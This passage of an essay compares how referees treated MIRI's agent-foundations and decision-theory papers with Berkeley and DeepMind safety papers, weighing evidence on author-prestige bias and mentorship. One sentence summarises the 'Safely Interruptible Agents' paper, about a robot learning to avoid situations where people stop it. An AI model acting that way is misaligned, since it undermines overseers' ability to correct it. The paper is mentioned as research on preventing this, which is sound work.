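| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One unexcited by the problem, one "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One could not confirm the main result, one saw little that was new |
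| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | no estimate | no estimate | 40% or more | Open Philanthropy did not have it reviewed |

His overall level of pessimism was about right. The chances of "good" he gave the four reviewed papers add up to 0.63, and one did well. But he had given that paper only a 10% chance. He had expected most readers not to understand it, and did not foresee how it would look to someone who knew theorem provers. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. The reviewer did not quite call it incorrect, but thought repairing the proof would take considerable effort.

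Soares was better at predicting what reviewers would object to. He foresaw the complaint that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored the usual simplifications in its field. For *Inductive Coherence*, he expected reviews like those MIRI had already received from IJCAI. He thought most reviewers would say that the paper was well written and the mathematics correct, but that they could not tell whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or what anyone could use it for. His summary is second-hand, but it is the best surviving indication of how referees at a leading general AI conference responded to MIRI.

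The omission of the grain of truth paper matters because Soares thought it more likely to impress reviewers than any of the four they read. The paper addresses an old problem in game theory. To learn how opponents behave, each player must start by giving some probability, the "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do. But if every player reasons about all the others, each player's strategy tends to be more complicated than any the others had considered. The paper describes a large class of players that avoids this problem, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

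Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work on which MIRI might have collaborated with Christiano, who was one of the judges. These rules probably excluded the grain of truth paper, since Christiano had co-authored the 2015 paper that introduced reflective oracles. The rules were reasonable for deciding on a grant, but the "unimpressive" verdict applies to a sample that left out some of MIRI's most publishable work, including a paper that had passed double-blind review at UAI.

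It also largely left out MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, which no outside expert reviewed in 2016. A very positive review later helped persuade Open Philanthropy that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and it made a $3.75 million grant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A funder can take a risk for that reason, but a conference referee has to decide whether a paper is good enough now and can't give it credit for a small chance of being extremely important later.

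### Two decision theories and the philosophy journals

MIRI's work on decision theory had to satisfy philosophers rather than computer scientists. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) set out MIRI's alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. Under this theory, people should ask what would follow if their way of making decisions led to one choice rather than another, instead of asking what their action will cause. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect already worked out what that way of deciding leads to, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box.

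Yudkowsky and Soares sent their paper on functional decision theory to a philosophy journal, which rejected it after a round of revisions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, had recommended inviting them to resubmit after major changes, but the editors decided against a second round because the paper still had serious problems. Schwarz later published most of his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

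Schwarz dislikes functional decision theory itself. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin you. Under the theory, you should refuse, since such a blackmailer rarely bothers people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But he accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, and says his disagreement was not a reason to reject the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the papers that journals publish.

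He thought a paper should be published if it made a significant point, was clear, placed itself correctly in the literature and supported its claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this one met only the first condition. Yudkowsky and Soares switched between asking what would happen if someone took one box and what would happen if the theory recommended it. The answers can differ, because if the box in front of you is empty, taking it gets you nothing, even if a different recommendation might have led the predictor to fill it.

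A deeper problem is that the theory asks people to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, which also causes the problem in the $5 and $10 example. Without some special way of reasoning about impossibilities, the theory could justify any choice. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as an open problem. Schwarz wanted to know much more about how they would handle it, and noted that they failed to mention two earlier proposals much like their own, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

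He also objected to their frequent claim that followers of the theory do better than other people. People known to refuse blackmailers are blackmailed less, but someone who already faces a blackmailer does better by paying, so the claim depends on how one measures success. In *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader more sympathetic to the theory calls some of his criticisms unfair and others plain wrong.

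Schwarz denies that the authors' status as outsiders caused the rejection. He notes that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and thinks this paper could probably have been accepted after a few more rounds of major changes. His denial doesn't settle the question, since people are poor judges of their own biases. A version with the authors' names on it had been online since 2017, and he knew Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory well enough to say that he had always struggled with it. But his objections are specific, and an anonymous paper with the same gaps would have deserved most of them. *The Journal of Philosophy* later published a defence of the same theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, so the theory was publishable, at least when someone trained in the field helped to present it.

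Stuart Armstrong had no more luck, although he worked at Oxford in the same institute as several well-known philosophers. He tried for years to publish what he calls anthropic decision theory, which concerns puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty. In that puzzle, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Philosophers argue over whether, when she wakes, she should put the probability of heads at a half or a third.

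Armstrong proposes asking what Sleeping Beauty should do, rather than what probability she should assign to tails. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total winnings, she should pay up to 67 cents, because tails gives her two winning tickets. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay no more than 50 cents. Someone who knows what she wants can therefore advise her without deciding which probability is correct.

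Seven journals rejected Armstrong's paper, including *Mind*, *The Philosophical Review* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Several asked for changes first, and a few times it came close to acceptance. According to Armstrong, some referees thought the idea was not important enough or were committed to the usual question about probabilities. Others blamed his explanations but disagreed about what was wrong with them. He thought the main problem was that the paper fell between established specialities, which his Oxford affiliation evidently did not overcome. But if each journal accepted 5% of submissions, a paper with average chances would be rejected by all seven about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), so seven rejections need no special explanation.

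### The complaints side by side

Reviewers questioned the depth of the theory and the soundness of the proofs in both groups of papers, so neither fault separates the two. Two CIRL referees thought its theory was straightforward or shallow, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought much the same of MIRI's theorems. The harshest CIRL referee and the first outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* each said that they could not accept a central argument as written. CIRL appeared at NIPS despite both criticisms.

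Experiments made more of a difference. Referees found the Berkeley papers' experiments too simple, but they had experiments to criticize. The algorithms in the two MIRI papers on logical uncertainty were too slow to run on anything interesting, and reviewers could not find even a worked example that persuaded them. The theorem-prover paper at least came with working code.

Referees of both sides' papers also asked for more motivation, though they meant different things by it. The CIRL referee who wanted an earlier example already understood what the model was for and could easily imagine a robot helping someone. The professor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* understood the definitions but not why anyone should want them. The IJCAI referees, as Soares described them, could not see what problem MIRI was trying to solve. The Berkeley paper could be fixed by moving an example forward from page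 six, but MIRI's papers would have taken much longer to fix, because its reasons for choosing these problems came out of years of discussion that referees had not followed.

The two sides' papers differed most clearly in their use of earlier research. One of the four CIRL referees called the paper's coverage of it very comprehensive, and even the harshest granted that the paper showed how its approach related to the state of the art. By contrast, specialists told MIRI that it had overlooked a standard framework in online learning and two similar theories in philosophy. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers could not tell whether a proof was unusually complicated because the problem was harder or because of "insufficient acquaintance with the relevant literature". Soares had good answers to some of these criticisms, but those answers should have been in the papers.

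This supports the view that referees were responding to the papers. But people mostly learn the literature, and which connections a referee will look for, from colleagues in the field, so an affiliation can affect the text even when it is hidden from referees. The evidence is also thin: seven reports on two accepted Berkeley papers, the reviews of a few MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy had selected for its own purposes, and one philosopher's account of one rejection.

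In 2017 Dewey considered whether AI researchers were ignoring agent foundations for social reasons. He thought MIRI's distance from academia explained some of it, but not most. The outside reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and praised one of them. Researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI promoted, such as how to build a machine that lets people correct it, so they were evidently willing to listen. But he attributed the lack of academic support for MIRI's work on decision theory to social dynamics and poor communication. The few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied that work thought highly of it. Schwarz's report supports his point about communication.

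## Whether referees favour well-known authors and institutions

Referees' reports can't show whether the referees would have judged a paper differently if somebody else had written it. The sponsorship explanation depends partly on whether they would have. If a famous name makes an otherwise identical paper more likely to be accepted, then Russell's or DeepMind's reputation could have directly helped some papers get accepted. Researchers have looked for this effect in several fields, including machine learning, but not in safety theory.

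### The WSDM experiment

The best-known test in computer science took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining that accepted 15.6% of submissions. WSDM had always let referees see who wrote each paper, and its program chairs ran an experiment before deciding whether to change that. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe it in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*. The chairs split the referees at random into two groups and sent each of 500 papers to two referees from each group. Only one group saw the authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing software.

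Tomkins and his colleagues counted authors as famous if they had at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 papers in a standard computer science bibliography. The 57 people who qualified had written or co-written 81 of the 500 papers. Universities counted as top if they were among the world's best 50 for computer science, and the top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook.

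The researchers used the blind referees' scores as a measure of each paper's quality. Referees who saw the names recommended papers from all three groups more often than this measure predicted. The results are odds multipliers, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A referee with a 30% chance of recommending acceptance has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.63 for a famous author gives 0.70, which is a chance of 41%.

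| Who wrote the paper | Odds multiplier | A 30% chance becomes | Range allowed by the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 41% | 31–52% |
| Top university | 1.58 | 40% | 32–50% |
| Top company | 2.10 | 47% | 36–59% |

A paper with both a famous author and a top university would go from 30% to about 52%, if the two effects combine as the statistical model assumes. That is a large advantage, but the ranges are wide, and the one for a famous author extends down to almost no effect.

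These are also individual referees' recommendations, not acceptances. The experiment ended before the referees discussed the papers and senior committee members made decisions, so Tomkins and colleagues say they can't draw statistical conclusions about which papers were accepted. All the referees could see the authors' names once the discussion began, but those who had first reviewed the papers without them did not revise their scores significantly more than the others.

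Referees who saw authors' names also bid to review 22% fewer papers than those who didn't, and their bids leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. Some of them may have reviewed a Google paper because they already liked that team's work.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a more serious problem, which arises if papers from top companies really are better on average. Two blind referees can measure quality only roughly, so if a company paper and another paper get the same blind score, the company paper is probably still better. A referee who sees names may rate it higher just because it is better, but the test will count this as bias. In simulations with no bias, the test could report bias at least half the time, though it should have done so only 5% of the time. Stelmakh and his colleagues argue only that the test can't establish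 that WSDM's referees were biased, not that they were unbiased.

### Same paper, different name

Some experiments avoid this problem by sending out one manuscript under different names. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, a longer account by Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) of their own experiment, summarizes one from medicine. Kanu Okike and colleagues invented a study of communication in the operating room and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. An orthopaedics journal sent it to referees, and 119 completed a review. The odds of a favourable review were about 3.1 times as high among referees who saw the names as among those who did not.

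Other researchers have found everything from a larger effect to none. *Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Huber and colleagues assigned more than 3,300 researchers to versions of an article with a prominent author, a less established author or no name. The prominent name raised the acceptance rate by as much as six times. A similar experiment varied the authors' country and institution across six disciplines and was inconclusive. In the late 1980s Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to an economics journal to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors from top institutions did not do significantly better when referees knew who they were, although those from middling institutions did.

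Russell is about as eminent in AI as the two surgeons were in their field, so the larger estimates may be more relevant to him than to most professors. But those estimates are for reviews in which every referee sees the author's name, and most referees at double-blind conferences probably do not see it.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) repeated WSDM's side-by-side comparison on 530 conference submissions. The submissions were to the Society for Judgment and Decision Making's conference, according to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025). The researchers showed the authors' names to half of their more than 100 referees, and each submission had at least three referees from each half.

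The referees who saw names favoured submissions with senior co-authors and those whose first authors were doctoral students or research scientists. The CIRL paper had both, with a doctoral student as first author and Russell as a senior co-author. These referees also rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. Their ratings predicted eventual publication about as well as those of referees who did not see names, and neither group's ratings predicted the quality of the talks.

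The largest effect was disagreement between referees. Only 40% of one group's highest-rated submissions were also among the other group's highest rated. "Our biggest surprise was the noise," Pleskac said in INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). He suggested picking a top group of submissions and choosing among them by lottery.

Referees in computer science disagree about as much. The two committees in the NIPS 2014 experiment reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers that both reviewed. One analysis estimated that between 38% and 64% of the papers the conference accepted would have been accepted again if it had repeated the selection. At WSDM, the correlation between two blind referees' scores for the same paper was 0.38, so one score accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the other.

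In the WSDM data, a famous author helped a paper as much as a rise of 0.61 standard deviations in its blind quality score. With a correlation of 0.38 between two referees' scores, the random part of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.67 on the same scale. A famous author therefore helped roughly as much as ordinary good luck in the choice of referees. But luck affects every paper, and only 16% of the papers had a famous author.

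### Evidence from ICLR

ICLR, a machine learning conference, publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers have studied it more closely than its rivals. In 2018 it began hiding authors' names from referees. In *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?*, Sun (2022) summarizes a study he and two colleagues did of 5,027 submissions from before and after the change. Once names were hidden, ratings fell significantly for papers from the most-cited third of research groups but did not rise for those from the least-cited third. The drop was moderate and probably changed few decisions, since many papers from the most-cited groups scored well enough to be accepted either way.

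Hiding authors' names also made referees disagree more, perhaps because a famous author's reputation had previously swayed them in the same direction. But papers that ICLR rejected after the change attracted far fewer citations over the next two years than those it had rejected before, which suggests that blind referees rejected fewer good papers. In 2020 the conference replaced its 10-point rating scale with a 4-point one, and Sun estimates that this reduced the advantage of prestigious groups about four times as much as hiding names had. Machine learning was growing very fast in these years, so other factors may have caused part of each change.

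Results like these can depend on how researchers measure fame. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* covers 2,439 papers from 56 computer systems conferences in 2017, some of which were double-blind, meaning that they hid authors' names from referees. If referees favour fame, one might expect more famous authors at the conferences that showed names. Those conferences did have more prolific authors. Each paper's most prolific author had an average of 272 earlier publications, against 231 at the double-blind conferences. But the double-blind conferences had more highly cited authors, with an average of 46 citations per paper against 34. Both differences were statistically significant. The study had no data on rejected papers, so neither comparison can show whether referees were biased.

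Two teams have studied how ICLR's area chairs treat borderline papers, and they disagree about whether prestige helps or hurts. Chen and colleagues took 5,313 borderline submissions from 2017 to 2022 and matched papers from high-ranking institutions with similar papers from elsewhere. The papers from high-ranking institutions did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.82, which would turn a 50% chance of acceptance into 45%. The uncertainty range only just reached no effect. Area chairs would produce this result if they were correcting for referees who had been too generous to well-known groups.

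Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025 and found a small gap in the opposite direction. Among papers with the same referee scores, those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted. They defined elite institutions much more narrowly than Chen and colleagues, who counted the top 20% or 30%, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

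The gap was almost entirely among papers posted online before the decision. For these, authors from outside the top 25 were at a 3.4-point disadvantage, compared with 0.2 points for papers with no preprint. One would expect this if area chairs were influenced by names they had learned from preprints. But authors choose whether to post a paper, and nobody knows which preprints the area chairs had seen.

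The statistical evidence is also weaker than these figures suggest. When Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels at random, the shuffled data often showed gaps as large as those for 2019–2025. They had committed in advance to repeating the analysis on ICLR 2026, and the 2.8-point gap they found there was larger than random shuffling usually produced.

They then looked for signs that area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If so, these authors' accepted borderline papers should have turned out better than those of more prestigious authors, but they received fewer citations. Citations also depend on fame, so this doesn't prove that the decisions were fair. Area chairs may have used an institution's name as a clue to quality, which double-blind review is supposed to prevent even when the clue is accurate.

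Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, examined referees' ratings of more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Ratings rose with the standing of the authors' institutions whether or not there was a preprint, but slightly more steeply when there was one. From unranked institutions to the world's top ten, ratings rose by an estimated 0.06 to 0.19 points more with a preprint than without one, on a scale from 0 to 10. The lowest estimate was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues regard the difference as an upper bound, because authors who posted preprints already came from better-ranked institutions.

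When they averaged the ranking over all of a paper's authors, the slope for papers without a preprint was 70% as steep as for papers with one. So most of the link between prestige and ratings remained when referees had no preprint to find. This is most likely because better-known institutions submit stronger papers on average, though some referees may have recognized the authors in other ways.

The same team had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions, changing only a line describing the author. Four of the models rated submissions 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the line described a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when it described a little-known one. This is relevant to conferences that now use AI reviewers, but it is weak evidence about the people who judged safety papers in 2016.

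### How referees learn who wrote a paper

Preprints are the most obvious way for referees to learn who wrote a paper. A little over half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2019 were online as preprints, and 21% of these, or roughly one in nine of all submissions, had been seen by at least one referee, according to *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023). Referees also come across work in talks, workshops and social media posts.

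Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed referees at two 2021 conferences, ICML and EC, a conference on economics and computation. More than a third admitted searching online for a paper they had to review. They did not count referees who found a paper by accident, or ask whether the searches succeeded. At ICML, about 11% of the referees asked about a preprint from a top-10 institution had seen it outside the review process, compared with 7% for other preprints.

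Referees can also guess who wrote a paper from its text and references, because researchers tend to cite their own earlier work. When three conferences asked referees to guess, 14% to 30% of reviews included a guess, and 72% to 85% of those guesses named at least one author correctly. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that identified authors 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had written at least 100 earlier papers. A professor with many publications is therefore easier to identify than a student or a small nonprofit with few.

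The closest comparison for safety theory may be ITCS 2023, a conference on theoretical computer science. Many theorists have opposed anonymous review, partly because they think a good track record gives referees more confidence in unusual ideas and in proofs that are hard to check. If they are right, a well-known author could especially help a paper on a strange topic. ITCS hid authors' names until a referee had submitted a review, then revealed them and let the referee change it.

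Shah analysed 451 of these reviews. The referee knew the authors in 24% of them, had a reasonable guess in 19% and had no idea in 56%. After seeing the names, referees changed only 7% of their scores, and the changes did not significantly favour better-ranked institutions. This is some evidence that names do not strongly affect the scores of theory papers. But referees may be reluctant to revise an opinion they have just written down, and the names might have had more influence if shown from the start.

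### What a name could have done for the Berkeley and DeepMind papers

According to Shah and colleagues, NIPS took submissions until the end of May 2016. The CIRL paper went online in June, while under review. The conference allowed preprints and asked referees "not to actively look for such submissions". A referee could have found the paper with its authors' names on it, or guessed from its subject that Russell or Abbeel was involved. Nothing in the four published reports suggests that any referee recognized the authors, although one who had would have had little reason to mention it.

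A made-up voting rule shows how much a leak might matter. Suppose a paper has six referees, each with an independent 30% chance of recommending it, and is accepted if at least three do. Its chance of acceptance is 26%, close to the actual rate at NIPS that year. If one referee learns that the author is famous and reacts as strongly as referees did at WSDM, the chance rises to 29%. If two do, the number we would expect to search for the paper at ICML's rate, it rises to 33%. If all six do, it rises to 48%. Real referees of the same paper are not independent, and area chairs do not simply count votes, but a famous name known to only one or two referees clearly helps a paper much less than one printed on the first page.

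The area chairs at NIPS are more likely to have favoured well-known names, since they could see them without any leak. CIRL's reviews were mixed, which left its area chairs room for judgement. If the paper would have had an even chance of acceptance without the names, an advantage as large as the 3.4 points at ICLR would raise that to about 53%. The WSDM multipliers for a famous author and a top university would together raise it to 72%, but they are for referees, and nobody has shown that area chairs react so strongly. Even then, 50 out of every 72 such papers accepted would have been accepted without the names. Russell's reputation may have helped the CIRL paper, but it was probably not the only reason the paper was accepted.

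Referees could more easily have learned of *Agent Incentives*' connection to DeepMind, because an early preprint carried the company's name. The favouritism found in the WSDM experiment was largest for top companies. No referee reports on the paper are public, so we cannot tell whether any referee knew of the connection or was influenced by it.

A name effect as small as the one at ICLR would hardly show, even over many papers. About 38% of the submissions that Ibrahim and colleagues could analyse were borderline. If 3.4 points is the right figure for borderline submissions with preprints, having an author from a top institution would produce a little over one extra acceptance for every 100 papers submitted. Russell's group submitted far fewer than 100 papers in its first years. To explain much of the difference between Berkeley and MIRI, names would have to matter at least as much as they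 did at WSDM, and the referees or area chairs would usually have to know who wrote the papers.

MIRI's name might also have counted against it. Some academics had a low opinion of the institute, and referees could have recognised its papers because its researchers posted preprints too. The experiments compare famous authors with unknown or anonymous ones, so they don't measure how referees treat a group they have heard of and distrust. That distrust could make the gap between a Berkeley paper and a MIRI paper larger than any of these estimates, but only for referees who knew whose work they were reading.

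ICML rejected a CHAI paper in 2018, and UAI accepted MIRI's grain of truth paper. Both decisions are the opposite of what we would expect if referees favoured well-known names. But two committees often disagree about the same paper, so neither decision is strong evidence against such a bias.

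## Whether supervision and experienced colleagues make the difference

Authors still benefit from what a senior colleague taught them about a venue when reviewers can't see their names. If sponsors help mainly by teaching, Russell's students kept that advantage under double-blind review, while most of MIRI's staff never had it. Nobody has measured the effect of such help at AI conferences. The nearest evidence comes from scientific journals and from MIRI's accepted papers.

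### The chaperone effect

In *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) studied whether scientists can publish in *Nature* as senior authors without having published there before. They used 6.1 million papers published from 1960 to 2012 in 386 journals covering mathematics, physics, chemistry, medicine and biology, including three multidisciplinary journals (*Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*). They treated the last author as the senior one because in many sciences the project leader is listed last.

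They called a senior author "new" if that person had never published in the journal, "chaperoned" if they had published there only as a junior author, and "established" if they had already been a last author there. For example, the biologist F. J. Weissing was new when he first appeared in *Nature*, as last author of a 1999 paper, and established by 2007, when he was last author of another. O. Leimar, a junior co-author of the 2007 paper, was last author of a *Nature* paper the next year and therefore counts as chaperoned.

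The basic measure is the number of chaperoned authors divided by the number of new ones. It is misleading by itself, because in a field with large teams most people will appear somewhere in the middle of an author list before they happen to appear at the end of one. Sekara and his colleagues therefore shuffled the names within every paper, counted again, and divided the real ratio by the shuffled one:

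C = (chaperoned ÷ new, real author lists) ÷ (chaperoned ÷ new, shuffled author lists)

Suppose a journal has 60 chaperoned authors and 40 new ones, a ratio of 1.5. If shuffling gives a ratio of 1, C is 1.5, and senior authors have been junior authors there more often than expected by chance. If shuffling also gives 1.5, C is 1, and there is no sign of a chaperone effect.

The average was 0.73 in mathematics, 0.91 in physics, 1.01 in chemistry, 1.21 in medicine, 1.41 in biology and 1.68 in the multidisciplinary journals. In *Nature*, a junior author's chance of later becoming a last author there rose from 10% after one paper to nearly 20% after four. In *Physical Review D*, a specialised physics journal, it was 25% regardless of how many papers they had. Experience of a particular journal therefore seems to matter most where competition is fierce and the readers come from many fields. NeurIPS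 fits that description better than a specialised physics journal does.

But Sekara and colleagues had no data on rejected papers, so they could not tell whether new authors are rare in *Nature* because the editors turn them down or because they seldom submit. Junior authors with four *Nature* papers also tend to work in strong groups, and might have succeeded without learning anything about the journal. Journal editors can normally see who wrote a paper, so reputation may account for part of the effect. Some of the skills the researchers think junior authors pick up, such as striking the right tone in a cover letter, are of little use at a double-blind conference, though knowing how to frame a result for the audience is useful anywhere.

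One of their findings favours skill over reputation as the explanation. They expected papers by new senior authors to be better than average, since these authors presumably had to meet a higher standard. In *Nature*, however, such papers received half as many citations over five years as those by chaperoned or established authors. If the editors had mainly been favouring people they knew, the outsiders they accepted should have been cited more than that. This is only modest evidence, because well-known groups attract citations partly by being well known.

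Mathematics is the closest of these fields to AI safety theory, but its figure of 0.73 may reflect the way mathematicians order names rather than the absence of a chaperone effect. They usually list authors alphabetically, as did three-quarters of the mathematics papers in the sample. Someone called Zhang is therefore often last from his first paper, while someone called Abbott almost never is, so few people move from a junior position to the last one. This pushes C below 1 whether or not experience matters. The researchers repeated the analysis without alphabetical papers and stood by their conclusions, but this left only a quarter of the mathematics papers.

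The method would have the same trouble with some safety theory. The logical induction papers list Scott Garrabrant first and his four co-authors alphabetically, so Jessica Taylor would count as the senior author because her surname puts her last. The sample also contained no AI conferences.

### A student without a supervisor

Open Philanthropy's advisers thought in 2016 that MIRI had lacked supervision. They compared the work they reviewed to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student would produce in one to three years, and they considered the word "unsupervised" particularly important. According to Open Philanthropy, they felt that a supervised student would be "substantially more productive" over the same period.

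The comparison is unflattering to MIRI, since seven people wrote the four papers that the advisers read. It is also very rough, because those seven had other work and Open Philanthropy offered the comparison as one way to summarize a conversation. The advisers did not compare MIRI's papers with real students' papers, and they were judging progress, not the chance of acceptance at a conference.

A supervisor would probably have caught some of the faults that reviewers found, such as odd notation and missing references. Reviewers also complained that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored the usual simplifications in online learning. Soares explained in his 2016 *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that most of those simplifications would have broken the link between the mathematics and the question MIRI cared about. A supervisor from online learning might well have steered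 the authors towards a more publishable paper on a question that interested them less.

Inexperience may explain some of the trouble. MIRI had done full-time technical research only since 2013, and most of its researchers had joined recently. Open Philanthropy worried that they had little contact with academia and that only one of them, Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. The researchers did know experienced people. The professor who wrote that MIRI's authors had no computer science sensibilities added that its steering committee "certainly has terrific folks" who had them. But sitting on a committee is much less work than correcting a draft, and the papers under review do not list these people as authors.

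*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, the reviewed paper that clearly impressed an outside expert, had a supervised graduate student, Ramana Kumar, as an author. He submitted his Cambridge doctoral dissertation, later issued as *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016), in May 2015, the year the paper appeared. This is only one paper, but it fits the advisers' comparison.

### MIRI's accepted papers, with and without outsiders

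If experienced colleagues make the difference, MIRI's staff should have done better when they wrote with outside co-authors. Testing this requires a rule about who counts as staff, because MIRI's publication list includes work by associates whose main jobs were elsewhere.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, one of the two UAI 2016 papers on the list, is the main case in doubt. A robot that loses reward when people have to stop it may learn to avoid the situations in which they do so, and the paper is about ways to prevent this. Its title page lists Laurent Orseau at DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford first and MIRI second. MIRI described Armstrong as a research associate when it announced the work in *New paper* (2016). Writing for Oxford, Pickles presented it in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* as a joint project of the university and the company.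 MIRI had reason to list the paper, but neither it nor Armstrong's 2018 NeurIPS paper with Sören Mindermann should count as a paper by MIRI's staff.

The table covers peer-reviewed technical papers on agent foundations that MIRI lists from 2014 on and that had at least one author on its staff. It leaves out book chapters and papers from workshops attached to larger conferences.

| Subject | Outside co-author | Venue |
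|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in self-improving agents | None | AGI 2014 |
| Self-referential versions of AIXI | None | AGI 2015 |
| Reasoning about choices an agent will not make | None | AGI 2015 |
| Logical induction, short version | None | TARK 2017 |
| Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources | None | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 |
| Reflection in the HOL theorem prover | Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | ITP 2015 |
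| Reflective oracles, short version | Paul Christiano | LORI 2015 |
| The grain of truth problem | Jan Leike, Australian National University | UAI 2016 |
| Functional decision theory | Ben Levinstein, Rutgers and Illinois | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 |

AGI is a specialised conference on artificial general intelligence, ITP covers theorem provers, and LORI is a meeting on logic and rationality that publishes proceedings. Three more papers on the list are hard to classify because their authors' positions at the time are unclear: one on logical uncertainty at AGI 2016, Ryan Carey's critique of CIRL, and one by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel.

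MIRI's staff published five of the nine papers without outside co-authors, so they could pass peer review on their own. But three of those five appeared at the AGI conference, while none of the four joint papers did. If outside co-authors made no difference to the venue, all three AGI papers would be staff-only by chance about 12% of the time. This difference is suggestive at best, and the authors chose where to submit. None of the nine papers appeared at NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI or IJCAI.

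The outside co-authors were not sponsors like Russell. Kumar was still a student, but he knew the venue. At ITP the year before, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had presented a machine-checked proof that the core of a similar theorem prover is sound, in *HOL with Definitions*. The paper with MIRI, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), built a model of HOL's logic inside HOL itself, which was close to Kumar's earlier work. He was the first author in 2014 and the last in 2015, so he would probably be a chaperoned author by the journal study's definition, although he and Fallenstein may just have listed their names alphabetically.

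Benja Fallenstein had proposed the paper's main theoretical idea earlier, and it had already passed review at the specialised AGI conference when MIRI's staff presented it alone. It got into a theorem-proving conference after somebody from that field had put it into working code. Soares wrote that MIRI chose the paper for Open Philanthropy's review mainly because of Kumar's contribution on the theorem-proving side. The later paper contained much more than the AGI paper, so the effect of Kumar's help can't be separated from that of the extra work.

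Leike brought a similar familiarity to the grain of truth paper. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lists him at the Australian National University and his co-authors at MIRI. FHI lists a second paper of his from UAI 2016, written with Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter. It concerns an agent that repeatedly picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, with probability proportional to how likely the hypothesis seems, and acts on it for a while. The four authors prove that this agent eventually does about as well, on average, as one that knew its environment from the start.

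Each of the two UAI 2016 papers on MIRI's list therefore had an author from this group of four, Leike on one and Orseau on the other. Both researchers were publishing at UAI anyway. They may have helped with the writing or suggested the venue. They may also have joined these projects because the subject already suited UAI.

The closest comparison is between two philosophy papers on functional decision theory. A journal rejected the one by Yudkowsky and Soares, whereas *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Levinstein, whom MIRI (2017) describes as a decision theorist. The title refers to a puzzle in which Death predicts whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and waits for him there. If a follower of causal decision theory decides to flee to Aleppo, he expects Death to be there and so has a reason to stay, but deciding to stay gives him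 a reason to flee. A follower of functional decision theory sees that Death will find him in either city, so he stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the journey.

Levinstein's help did not make acceptance quick. MIRI announced the paper in March 2017, and its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported 32 months later that the journal had accepted it. The comparison is also imperfect because the two papers had different referees and made different arguments for the theory.

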